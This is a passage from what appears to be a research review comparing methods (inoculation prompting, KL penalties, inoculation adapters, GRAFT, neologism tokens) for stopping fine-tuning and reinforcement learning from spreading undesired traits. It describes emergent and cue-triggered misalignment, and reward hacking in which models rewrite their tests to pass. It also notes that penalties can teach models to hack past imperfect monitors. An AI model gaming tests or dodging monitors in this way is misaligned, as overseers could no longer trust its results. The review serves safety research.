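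Results varied a lot between setups, and the confidence intervals on the averages are wide. In the French extreme-sports setup, for example, the plain and gated adapters suppressed the unwanted behaviour more than inoculation prompting did at similar retention, while the complementary-gated adapter did about the same as inoculation prompting. Incoherent answers do not explain the adapters' success, since the plain and gated versions were about as coherent as models trained on clean data, or more so. The complementary-gated version was less coherent than those models in three setups, but never clearly less coherent than models given ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data.

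### Traits a prompt can't elicit

Riché and colleagues included the last three setups in the table to test what happens when the model can't or won't show the undesired trait on request. In the cipher setup, every training answer was enciphered French. Each word's first letter moved forward seven places in the alphabet, the second eight, the third nine and so on, wrapping from Z to A, so "oui" became "vcr". The model could not write this way when instructed to, and it never saw an ordinary French word during fine-tuning. The aim was to teach it to answer in French without the cipher.

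The model learned the cipher slowly under ordinary fine-tuning. The quality of the decoded French was close to zero after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000. All three inoculation adapters produced models that answered in French without reliably using the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not prevent the model from learning the cipher.

Inoculation prompting failed again in the hate speech setup, where the untrained model refused to write hate speech even when the prompt asked for it. The adapters suppressed the trait. In the base model setup, the model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it responded unreliably to the prompt. Only the three adapters reduced flattery there, and only partially. Steering did well in the other two setups, and CAFT did slightly better than inoculation prompting across all three setups.

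Wichers and colleagues used inoculation prompting successfully on a base model, so these results don't mean that it never works on such models. Their coding data also taught the model to follow instructions, which may have made the prompt more effective as training went on.

Three controls help to explain the adapters' results:

- A random adapter of the same size as the trained one did about as well as no adapter at all. The benefit therefore doesn't come from disturbing the training with extra weights.
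- An adapter trained on an unrelated trait, such as capitals in the setup with financial advice, gave some suppression in several setups but much less than the right adapter. It also reduced the desired trait, perhaps because the model learned both traits as something to do only when that adapter was present.
- An adapter trained on the same user requests as the task data suppressed no more than one trained on a different collection. A developer could therefore train one adapter on an easily obtained set of examples and reuse it for other tasks.

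In most setups, attaching the right adapter also lowered the loss at the start of fine-tuning. This fits the idea that the model already predicts the undesired part of the answers and so has less to learn about it.

### Why the KL penalty wins and loses

Experiments with the KL penalty differ in what the penalty acts on and how far the desired trait should spread, which explains why their results seem to contradict each other.

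| Experiment | Text on which the penalty applies | Where the desired trait should appear | Result for the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azarbal and colleagues, medical advice | General alignment examples | Medical questions only | Among the two best methods |
| Azarbal and colleagues, arithmetic | Corrections about capital cities | Mathematics | Promising, but with wide intervals |
| Kaczér and colleagues | The harmful training examples | The training subject only | Strong suppression, half the lesson lost |
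| Riché and colleagues | Neutral requests and answers | Everywhere | Weakest of the older methods |

Part of the explanation is Riché and colleagues' objection that narrow-lesson experiments reward methods for blocking all generalisation. In their setups, the KL penalty works against both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Suppose the original model starts an answer to a neutral question with an English word 99% of the time and a French one 1% of the time. If fine-tuning changes this to 10% and 90%, the KL divergence at that token is about 3.8, a large penalty, even though the developer wants this change.

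The arithmetic experiment suggests a more precise version of this argument. Azarbal and colleagues wanted the mathematical skill to generalise, and the KL penalty still did fairly well. It barely penalised better arithmetic, which hardly changes how a model answers questions about capital cities, but it did penalise a greater willingness to agree with false claims about them. The KL penalty therefore seems to suit desired traits that don't change the model's answers on the penalty's text, even when those traits spread elsewhere.

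There is also good reason to test whether a trained behaviour can be confined to one context. Azarbal and colleagues give the example of a model that manages workers. Modest power-seeking might be useful in that role but would be worrying elsewhere. Companies that fine-tune models for customers have a similar need. Experiments of this kind are a poor test of methods for teaching a general style or skill, but Riché and colleagues' nine setups are an equally poor test of confining a behaviour to one subject, because all their desired traits are meant to spread.

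The choice of text for the penalty may also have contributed to the disagreement. Alignment examples concentrate the penalty on situations where good and bad behaviour differ, while neutral text spreads it over everything. Riché and colleagues did not test the penalty on alignment examples, so their comparison can't show how much this matters. Alignment examples probably wouldn't make the method work in the French setups, because answers to English alignment prompts would also change into French. They might help more with a trait such as technical terminology, which the model would have little reason to use on many alignment examples.

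### What both kinds of experiment leave out

Most of the traits in the two-trait experiments are artificial. Riché and colleagues used one language model to rewrite existing answers to add the traits and another to score the results. They discarded examples that showed a trait too weakly and, when they had more than they needed, kept the strongest. Real training data are likely to contain weaker traits that appear irregularly and are harder to separate. An answer can also be in French without being in capitals, or the reverse, whereas confidence and overclaiming, for instance, may depend on much of the same behaviour.

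The flaws in the data are also easy to spot. Azarbal and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher who read their examples could predict the problem, for instance by noticing that the user in the arithmetic data is always right. This matters most for inoculation prompting, steering and inoculation adapters, because they need someone to name the undesired trait before training. Having a language model read the data and write the inoculation prompt might solve this. The small experiment with Qwen2.5-7B described above used a related approach, in which the prompts were based on features of the model's internal activations. These prompts suppressed the undesired trait in the data well but often failed to stop other bad traits that emerged alongside it.

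The training runs are short. Riché and colleagues train for one pass through their data, about 156 weight updates for 5,000 examples in batches of 32. Longer training could change the ranking of the methods. In preliminary experiments with the coding and Reddit data, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation prompting may suppress less as training continues, possibly because the model gradually loses its original understanding of the prompt. But Azarbal and colleagues found that longer training improved the trade-off for the KL penalty in the medical experiment.

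## Tests that change the prompt after training

Most of the experiments described so far scored each model under one ordinary system prompt, often "You are a helpful assistant." But companies and users write their own prompts, and a trait that is rare under one prompt may be common under another. Suppose ordinary training makes 40% of a model's answers misaligned, whatever the prompt. A method lowers the rate to 2% under the ordinary prompt, but to 30% under a prompt that resembles the training examples. If the model gave no misaligned answers before training, the method's suppression is 95% under the ordinary prompt and 25% under the other.

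Conditionalisation ties a trait to features of the training prompt, so the trait can look suppressed only because the test prompt lacks those features.

### When the training prompt differs from the test prompt

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the undesired trait to the training prompt, which also makes that prompt different from the test prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning usually uses the same neutral prompt for training and testing, so a lower score for the inoculated model could come from either the request or the difference between prompts.

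Riché and Warncke tried to separate the two by rerunning seven setups from the original inoculation studies with two added kinds of training prompt. The first is a fixed irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about Venus, which changes the wording but contains no request. The second is a large set of rephrased inoculation prompts, which all include the request for the trait but give the model no fixed wording to attach its behaviour to. The table shows their ratings of the strength of the evidence for three effects.

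| Setup | Irrelevant prompt weakens a trait | Inoculation prompt weakens both traits | Rephrasing restores some of the desired trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playfulness | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | Opposite effect | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacks | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
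| Code that cheats on its test | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

When French was the desired trait and playfulness the undesired one, a fixed request for playfulness suppressed both. With thousands of rephrasings, most of the French came back and playfulness rose only slightly. In most other setups, rephrasing brought back the undesired trait too. In the reward hacking setup, it removed most of the protection against emergent misalignment. Varied wording may also weaken genuine inoculation, so this result doesn't prove that the protection came only from the fixed wording.

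Even switching from one neutral prompt to another reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained under Qwen's default system prompt and tested under "You are a helpful assistant." showed much less of it than models trained and tested under the same prompt.

An inoculation prompt can also ask for exactly what the training answers contain, such as harmful medical advice when the data consist of it. The prompted model then already predicts the answers and learns almost nothing, so its low misalignment score resembles the score from training with a learning rate of zero. In the insecure code setup, a prompt asking for general malice did not work, but one asking directly for insecure code did.

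Riché and Warncke ran each condition with one seed, mostly on small models, and could not reproduce some of the original starting scores. They conclude that conditionalisation explains part of the benefit of inoculation prompting, that its share varies between setups, and that genuine inoculation accounts for most of the benefit when the method works well. A study that changes the training prompt therefore needs a control with an irrelevant prompt, and should test each model under the prompt it was trained with.

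### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues call a model conditionally misaligned if it misbehaves broadly, but only when the prompt contains cues from its training data. They tested for this after applying three common remedies: mixing harmful examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

One experiment mixed harmful and ordinary training data, using 3,000 generated fish recipes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 ordinary recipes for other dishes. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were fine-tuned on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. The models then answered the eight standard questions used to test for emergent misalignment, and a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea. No model gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions. But GPT-4o trained on the 20% mixture gave misaligned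 answers 8.7% of the time when a bored user was on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% of the time when a user wanted quick money in the maritime industry. Its accuracy on a general test of truthfulness was unchanged.

The effect was larger when the researchers mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%, so the share of insecure code made little difference. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 31.2% and 43.3%.

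Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training builds both a general tendency to misbehave and tendencies tied to particular contexts, and that the remedies mostly remove the general tendency. This is plausible when the training data are mixed, with harmless examples showing good behaviour in conversation and harmful ones showing bad behaviour in code. A model can fit both by acting differently in each context.

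Harmless training afterwards left much less misalignment. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding format, about ten times its rate under the ordinary prompt. The security-course control from the original work on emergent misalignment had seemed to remove the broad effect, but GPT-4.1 trained this way still gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test prompt mentioned preparing material for a class. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

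With inoculation prompting, it was harder to predict which prompts would bring out the undesired behaviour. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with a prompt describing an evil assistant, it gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described a truthful or direct assistant. The same system prompts did not have this effect on the model before training or on a model trained on secure code.

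In another experiment, models were trained on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and about 3,000 harmless ones. A model trained without inoculation identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when tested with the answer format of the 90 examples. Seven of ten inoculated models did so in at most 1% of answers without a system prompt, but nearly always with the inoculation prompt restored. Prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back. Results varied widely between seeds, and one test prompt produced the persona in 0% of answers from some models and 90% from others. When models were trained with a differently worded inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under prompts very close to that wording.

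Training a model on its own answers reduced the problem in some models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When they restored that prompt, 11.6% of answers to the general questions were misaligned if the training answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, and 21.6% if they came from another model. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training answers cut DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rate under the restored prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%.

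### Measuring leakage

Leakage occurs when a model shows the undesired trait under prompts that don't ask for it. Measuring it requires a set of such prompts, and Riché and colleagues sort theirs into six categories. The examples below come from their setup in which the undesired trait is writing in capitals.

| Category | What the system prompt contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No system prompt |
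| Irrelevant | An unrelated role | An astronomer |
| Structure | The grammar of the inoculation prompt with other content | An instruction to write in italics |
| Negated | The opposite of the inoculation prompt | An instruction not to write in capitals |
| Keyword | Words from the inoculation prompt in a harmless sense | A designer who works with capitalised headings |
| In-domain | A role connected with the subject of the training data | A writer of advertising slogans |

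The categories "none" and "irrelevant" are baselines. If the trait appears more often in any of the other four, this suggests that the model associates it with something in its training prompt or data. The untrained model's rate also matters because a prompt can elicit the trait without training. In the capitals setup, for example, keyword prompts slightly increased the use of capitals even before fine-tuning.

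Riché and colleagues ran these tests in three setups in which inoculation prompting was already known to leak. Inoculation prompting leaked in all four suspicious categories, while the plain inoculation adapter leaked no more than the untrained model. The gated adapter leaked weakly in one setup, and the complementary-gated adapter leaked clearly in two, though still much less than inoculation prompting. The adapters probably leak less because the developer discards the inoculation adapter before deployment, so a user can't recreate the condition under which the model learned the trait. The adapters rank in the opposite order on retention, so a plot of retention against suppression under one prompt would hide the gated versions' greater leakage.

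Riché and colleagues also worried that the adapters might leave triggers that none of their categories covered. They used Petri, an automated auditing tool, to hold 20 ten-turn conversations with each model. For each model, they kept the 50 user prompts that drew out the most harm, then tested every model on the combined set. The plain and gated adapters did no worse than the untrained model. The researchers call this weak evidence that the adapters remove such triggers.

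### Showing the model where each trait belongs

If every training example has the same inoculation prompt, no example shows that the model should write French without that prompt, or that it should avoid capitals under other prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* argues that the lack of this information causes both the leakage and the loss of the desired trait. Stratified inoculation prompting provides the information through a few clean examples.

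With 5,000 examples, the main version repeats 250 clean ones about five times each to fill 1,250 training positions. The other 3,750 positions hold mixed examples with the inoculation prompt. The clean examples get four kinds of prompt in roughly equal numbers:

- Neutral prompts describe a general assistant.
- Unrelated statements give a fact about something else.
- Opposite requests ask for the reverse of the undesired trait without using words such as "not".
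- Direct negations quote the inoculation prompt and tell the model not to follow it.

The neutral and unrelated prompts train the model to show the desired trait in ordinary contexts. The opposite requests and negations train it to avoid the undesired trait even when the prompt resembles the inoculation prompt.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* averages leakage over six categories similar to those in the table above. The stratified method leaked less than ordinary inoculation prompting in every setup, including under categories that the training prompts did not cover, but it leaked more on average than training on fully clean data. Giving the clean examples a single neutral prompt was less reliable. In the poetic style setup, it caused more leakage than inoculating every example, and more than the varied prompts did.

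Repeating the clean examples reduced leakage to about the level reached with 25% or 50% distinct clean examples and no repetition. Repetition did not reliably increase retention of the desired trait in an earlier version of the study with five setups, but increased it on average in the full version with six setups.

Mislabelling mixed examples as clean does far more damage than the opposite error, even though the same error rate affects fewer positions. Putting mixed examples in 20% of the clean positions affects 250 of the 5,000 positions, while putting clean examples in 20% of the inoculated positions affects 750. A mixed example labelled as clean directly trains the model to show the undesired trait under an ordinary prompt, whereas a clean example under the inoculation prompt only weakens the link between that prompt and the trait. The study tested only random errors, but a real classifier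 might repeatedly miss the same subtle form of the trait.

After training with the stratified method, the inoculation prompt still triggers the trait. The researchers replaced up to 50% of the mixed answers under that prompt with clean ones, which weakened the trigger roughly in proportion to the share replaced. They also tied the trait to a password that a company could filter out of users' requests. Incorrect or altered passwords drew out much less of the trait than the correct one, but sometimes still drew out some.

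### A trigger that users can't type

Any user can type an English inoculation prompt, so in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace it with a neologism, a new token added to the model's vocabulary. They delete the token before release, after which typed text can never be converted into it.

They first freeze the model and train only the two vectors that represent the new token, using about a thousand pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair respond to the same request, but only one has the undesired trait. Some training questions ask which answer shows more of the behaviour that the token names. Next they fine-tune a LoRA adapter on the task data. Half of the training positions hold mixed examples, with the token as their whole system prompt, and the other half hold clean examples with varied ordinary prompts. Finally they delete the token's two vectors.

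Africa and Holmes report three measures. In their extreme-sports setup, these are:

- The trigger rate is the share of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions when the system prompt contains the English inoculation prompt, a paraphrase of it or a one-word edit.
- Leakage is the average danger of the model's sports advice, from 0 to 1, over six categories of prompt that don't ask for dangerous advice.
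- Retention is the share of sports answers that include some historical background, the desired trait, when the system prompt is empty or neutral.

The table gives their results for this setup, averaged over three seeds. Each cell lists Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B in that order.

| Method | Trigger rate (%) | Leakage | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54 / 39 / 2 | 0.89 / 0.77 / 0.43 | 90 / 95 / 50 |
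| Inoculation prompting | 44 / 29 / 14 | 0.29 / 0.19 / 0.42 | 19 / 14 / 26 |
| Rephrased inoculation prompts | 55 / 39 / 9 | 0.65 / 0.22 / 0.56 | 72 / 23 / 45 |
| Inoculation adapter | 8 / 44 / 1 | 0.32 / 0.22 / 0.32 | 3 / 6 / 1 |
| Stratified inoculation prompting | 32 / 20 / 12 | 0.14 / 0.12 / 0.24 | 96 / 77 / 49 |
| Password-locked stratified prompting | 4 / 5 / 3 | 0.13 / 0.12 / 0.24 | 97 / 66 / 44 |
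| GRAFT | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.11 | 89 / 13 / 76 |
| Neologism inoculation prompting | 0 / 6 / 1 | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.22 | 99 / 89 / 49 |

The neologism and stratified methods have similar leakage, but on Qwen the trigger rate is 32% for the stratified method and 0.1% for the neologism method. OLMo responded to the English request 14% of the time after inoculation prompting and 2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, so in this case inoculation prompting created the trigger.

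The inoculation adapter almost erased the desired trait, a much worse result than in Riché and colleagues' own comparison. Clean examples may explain part of the difference, since the stratified and neologism methods depend on them and the original adapter method does not use them. Plain inoculation prompting also lost most of the historical background. The table includes only one version of the adapter, so it doesn't show whether the gated versions, which are better at retention, would have kept more.

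GRAFT, which deletes the weights that learned from flagged examples, leaked least but kept only 13% of the desired trait on Gemma, against 89% for the neologism. The harmful examples also contained historical background, so deleting those weights removed some of the desired trait. On Gemma, every GRAFT run diverged at the learning rate its developers recommend, and none of the lower rates that Africa and Holmes tried kept the trait in more than 19% of test answers. They also flagged every harmful example, so their test didn't measure GRAFT's main advantage, which is that it tolerates a monitor that misses some. On OLMo, GRAFT kept more of the trait than the neologism did, 76% against 49%.

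Across the four main tasks, the neologism method kept between 15% and 49% of the desired trait on OLMo, but it failed on two further tasks. On Qwen, models trained with the method to agree with users' arithmetic accepted wrong answers 27% of the time without any trigger, against 18% for the stratified method and 30% for ordinary fine-tuning. The neologism method also failed to contain harassment in replies to Reddit posts. The token can't help when the trait spreads without any prompt.

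The method hides the undesired trait but does not remove it, since the trait returned when the token's vectors were put back. Deleting a new token is also not enough by itself to hide the trait. In a control, the token kept the vectors of the ordinary word "thing", from which training normally starts. On Qwen and Gemma, typing "thing" then brought the trait back almost as strongly as the token did.

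### Looking for suppressed misalignment inside the model

A model that behaves well under an ordinary prompt may never have learned to misbehave, or it may have learned to do so only under its training prompt, and its answers look the same in both cases. One researcher therefore compared the internal activations of six versions of Qwen2.5-14B: the original, one trained on correct medical advice, and four trained on bad medical advice. Of those four, one was trained with no system prompt, one with a description of an evil assistant, one with a few neutral facts, and one with 2,500 paraphrases of the evil description.

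To find a direction associated with misalignment, the researcher averaged the activations of the model trained on bad advice without a prompt, then subtracted the original model's average. Removing this direction from the misaligned model cut the misalignment rate from 24.9% to 3.9%, while removing a random direction of the same size cut it only to 21.1%.

With no system prompt at test time, the misaligned model gave misaligned answers to 37.4% of questions unrelated to medicine, compared with 3.7% for the original model. The rate was 3.6% for the model trained with the evil prompt, 14.3% for the one trained with the neutral facts and 16.7% for the one trained with the paraphrases. But when the researcher restored the training prompts of those three models, their activations moved to about halfway between those of the misaligned model and those of the model trained on correct advice.

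Adding the evil prompt back also brought back the bad medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely medical answers matched the bad advice in the training data, the model trained with the evil prompt scored 0.05 without that prompt and 0.79 with it. The ordinary model scored 0.77. Training with the prompt had therefore taught the model to give the bad advice about as well as the ordinary model did, but only when the prompt was present.

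The direction is an imprecise measure of misalignment. The model trained on correct advice behaved like the original, but its activations lay 61% of the way from the original's to the misaligned model's, so much of the direction reflects medical training.

The behavioural results also had to be compared with those of the original model. Restoring the evil prompt raised the misalignment rate on the eight standard questions from 0% to 36.8%, but the original model reached 39.7% under the same prompt, so the rise alone is not evidence of hidden misalignment. For the model trained with neutral facts, restoring those facts raised the rate from 0.4% to 22.6%, while the original model's rate stayed at 0.2%. Factual statements that the model had not seen in training had a similar effect. This matters because real system prompts often contain facts, such as the date or a product description.

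An irrelevant training prompt therefore suppressed the undesired behaviour less and left a trigger that ordinary prompts could set off by accident. This result comes from one model and one data set. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, harmless prompts also triggered undesired behaviour in GPT-4.1 trained with the evil prompt, so a meaningful inoculation prompt may not always leave a narrower trigger.

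### Whether leakage needs its own axis

Retention and suppression under one prompt are not enough to compare methods that change the training prompt or mix harmful data with harmless data, because two models with the same scores can behave very differently when the prompt changes. Comparisons should therefore measure leakage too. Whether a high trigger rate counts against a method depends on the trait. A model should write in capital letters when a user asks for them, but it should not give dangerous medical advice on request.

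A third axis puts more methods on the Pareto frontier, so a developer might prefer to keep two axes and score suppression on the category of prompt where it is weakest. This is stricter than averaging, which would turn a rate of 30% in one category and zero in five others into 5%. But the highest of several noisy measurements tends to overstate the true rate, so this score requires more answers per category. The untrained model also has to be tested with each prompt, as the test with the restored evil prompt shows.

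A finite list of prompts can prove that a model leaks and can rank methods tested on the same list, but it can't prove that a model doesn't leak. If a tester drew 20 prompts at random from those that users send and none caused the trait, up to about 14% of users' prompts could still cause it, at 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to a handwritten list, because its prompts are not a random sample.

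The number of answers per prompt also matters. If a model still gives undesired answers 0.41% of the time, as GPT-4o did after harmless training, a test with 100 answers would contain none of them about two times in three.

Dubiński and colleagues could write their test questions because they knew what was in the training data. Someone who had never seen the recipes would have had no reason to mention fish. A developer usually has the data and can base tests on its subjects, formats and wording, but an outside auditor often can't.

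Automated search can add prompts to a handwritten list. On the sports and finance tasks, none of 21 handwritten prompts raised the average danger of the neologism models' advice more than 0.02 above the untrained model's. Africa and Holmes then used a search that has access to the model's weights. With the most effective prompt it found on sports, the neologism version of Gemma gave believable dangerous advice in 71% of answers, compared with 78% for the stratified method and 5% for the untrained model. With the same kind of search, no GRAFT model exceeded 2.5% on either task. The result for the handwritten prompts also depended on the score. When the researchers rescored those answers for dangerous advice that a beginner might believe, one prompt raised the share of such answers on Gemma by 37 percentage points.

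## Reinforcement learning experiments and reports from production training

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers fixed the training answers before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers during training. The undesired trait in the reinforcement learning experiments here is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task.

Suppose a model solves a programming problem honestly in 35% of its attempts, while a trick that it almost never tries always earns full reward. When the model tries the trick, that attempt scores above the average of its group, so training makes the trick more likely. The trick becomes more common over later batches until almost every attempt uses it. Few honest attempts are then left to reinforce, and the model may get worse at the task. The timing depends on when the model first finds the trick, so two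 runs that differ only in their seed can end very differently.

Retention here means true task success, usually measured on a version of the task without the loophole. Suppressing hacking can improve retention, because hacking displaces honest attempts at the task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares each method with the untrained model, a model trained with the loophole open and a model trained with it closed. The model trained with the loophole closed has the same role as the clean-trained model in fine-tuning experiments.

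### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which researchers can count hacks exactly. The model receives some numbers and a target, such as 44, 19 and 35 with a target of 98, and has to write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it, and earns the reward if the test passes. Because it can edit both files, it can also earn the reward by changing the test or the problem. A second score, not used in training, checks the expression against the original problem. An attempt that earns the reward but fails this check is a hack.

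Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed its own test, a common filter for such data, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in more than 96% of attempts, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly hacked.

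Khalifa and colleagues tested several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, and all of them cut hacking below 20%. A strict instruction not to edit the tests reduced true success to zero, while with a milder one it settled near 40%. With inoculation prompting, true success fell early in training and only partly recovered. With reward penalties, it kept improving. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning gave the best result, about 78% true success with almost no hacking.

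The penalties worked well partly because every hack in Countdown-Code involves editing a file, so a simple file comparison catches them all. Real monitors miss some hacks, so a penalty can teach a model to hack undetected.

### GRAFT with an imperfect monitor

Ward and colleagues used Countdown-Code to test GRAFT, which directs the updates from flagged attempts into weights that the developer later deletes. After the same preliminary fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B hacked in 4.7% of attempts. Their monitor flagged every attempt that replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other kind of hack. They ran GRAFT with eight seeds and each baseline with three.

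Without intervention, the model hacked in most attempts, and two of three runs collapsed, leaving average task success far below the starting model's. A reward penalty eliminated the hack the monitor could detect, but another hack remained in about 26% of attempts. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced hacking without eliminating it, and both had lower task success than GRAFT.

GRAFT's model hacked in up to 38% of attempts while both sets of weights were active, and in 1.6% after the researchers deleted the forget adapter. They describe its success rate on problems without the loophole as roughly 16 points above the starting model's, but their detailed results show a 19-point gain, from 60.2% to 79.2%.

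A control without routing updated both adapters on every attempt and still deleted one at the end. It solved about as many problems as GRAFT but hacked in roughly 22% of attempts, so routing explains GRAFT's low hacking rate but not its gain in skill.

Ward and colleagues ranked the models by the reward they earned minus twice their rate of detected hacks. Apart from GRAFT, the best model by this measure was trained with the penalty and hacked in 28% of attempts, so a developer who could see only the hacks the monitor detected would have chosen badly.

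The comparison favours GRAFT in some respects. Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties fail, and did not measure how often penalties fail in practice. They tuned the learning rate for GRAFT, the penalty and steering, but not for inoculation prompting. In a variant where only half the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on hacking, and every method reached about the same task success, because a model that always hacked when it could still had honest attempts to learn from. GRAFT's lead in task success therefore seems to depend on hacking crowding out honest attempts.

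The trained models were also tested on LeetCode programming problems altered to allow hacks. GRAFT's model hacked in 39.6% of attempts before the deletion and 9.9% after it, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. The deleted weights had therefore learned something more general than one trick. When the prompts looked less like those in training, the tendency to hack mostly disappeared, and the deletion lowered task success by 3 to 7 points.

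### Smaller environments and the role of the anchor

Ward and colleagues also trained the very small model SmolLM2-135M in six toy environments where half the prompts allowed no hack. In one, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is and earns a small bonus for each emphatic word, such as "actually". The monitor flags three of the four words that earn the bonus. When training included a penalty, the model used only the fourth, unflagged word.

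Models trained with GRAFT hacked least on average of all the methods and scored higher on the task than the untrained model. They often scored lower on the task than models trained with the penalty, so Ward and colleagues place GRAFT on the Pareto frontier without claiming that it dominates. GRAFT models also hacked less than penalty-trained models when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could recognise.

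Some of the retained skill may come from the anchor attempts, which the model makes using only the weights it will keep. In Countdown-Code, these attempts were on LeetCode problems and made little difference. GRAFT without them scored 77.8% on the task and hacked in 0.4% of attempts, and training on LeetCode alone improved Countdown success only slightly. In the toy environments, the anchor attempts were on the same task, with a penalty for flagged hacks. Without them, task success fell almost to zero in two environments and below the untrained model's in a third.

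In another version, the anchor attempts used only prompts that allowed no hack. GRAFT's final models did not hack even with 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor attempt. But training on the anchor prompts often recovered the skill as well, and Ward and colleagues could not rule out that these prompts produced GRAFT's gains. A developer with plenty of loophole-free tasks that closely resemble the real one might not need GRAFT. It is more useful when loophole-free tasks are scarce or only loosely related to the real one.

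GRAFT failed in two toy experiments. In an environment based on addition, swapping the words that the monitor could and couldn't detect raised GRAFT's hacking rate to about 60%. In a sorting task, after the researchers removed an instruction that had helped the model tell the two kinds of prompt apart, the model hacked on every prompt and never learned to sort. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest attempts worthwhile.

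The largest test used Qwen3-32B and supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues trained on records of stronger models working through programming tasks over many steps. Half of the records contained hacks, and a fifth of those were labelled. They tested the trained models on 99 new tasks, with and without an explicit request to hack.

When asked to hack, GRAFT's model never did, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data both hacked in about 30% of tasks, and GRAFT without routing hacked in roughly 80%. GRAFT solved as many tasks honestly as the perfectly filtered model. Without the request, most methods hacked in fewer than 5% of tasks, and GRAFT without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had one training run, and zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Ward and colleagues note that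 a model that ignores a request to hack is disobeying its user, which a developer may not want.

GRAFT retained less of the desired behaviour in Africa and Holmes's test on Gemma, where the flagged examples also showed the desired trait. By contrast, hacking attempts on Countdown-Code usually contain little arithmetic worth learning.

### Inoculation and KL penalties in reinforcement learning

Inoculation prompting has an additional drawback in reinforcement learning. A prompt that asks for hacking changes the model's attempts, so the model may discover hacks sooner and make fewer honest attempts. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant, recontextualisation. As Ward and colleagues describe it, the model makes its attempts under the ordinary prompt, and the inoculation prompt appears only when the training procedure computes the update. The model therefore explores as it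 normally would, but learns from any hacks it finds as if it had been instructed to hack.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) compares ordinary inoculation prompting with two KL penalties. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems where a solution could replace the function that tested it. One penalty, called policy KL, discourages departures from the original model on the training attempts. The other, persona-preserving regularisation, applies only to answers given without a system prompt, while training uses a prompt that describes a programmer. The table averages the reported scores over four test prompts.

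| Method | True success (%) | Hacking rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1 | 37.6 |
| Policy KL | 40.3 | 0 |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2 | 0.1 |

The policy penalty stopped hacking mostly by preventing the model from learning, much as the KL penalty on the task data did in Kaczér and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Persona-preserving regularisation kept the gain in true success, probably because it left the model freer to change under the training prompt. The researchers suggest that it prevents hacking even under that prompt by making the model less likely to try a hack. The evidence about retention is much weaker than the evidence about hacking. The differences in hacking are large, but ordinary training added only 4.5 points of true success, and some of the scores varied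 by more than that between runs.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a KL penalty to the model's predictions on the words of the prompt, but not to its answers. On three tasks, hacking stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training. True accuracy matched or exceeded that of ordinary training. As in the fine-tuning experiments, the effect of a KL penalty seems to depend on the text it is applied to.

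### Average rates and failed runs

In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, inoculation prompting gave its lowest hacking rate, 23.3%, when the test had no system prompt, with a spread of 17.4 points across runs. An average like this is hard to interpret because a rate of 20% over ten runs could mean that every model hacks in a fifth of its attempts, or that two models always hack and eight never do. A developer who trains one model would be certain to have a moderate problem in the first case, but would have a one-in-five chance of a useless model in the second.

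Wong and colleagues ran every condition with ten seeds and report the share of runs that end up hacking. They count a run as hacking if hacks outnumber correct answers during training. To keep a collapsed model from counting as a success, they also count a run as hacking if the model solves fewer than half as many problems as it did before training.

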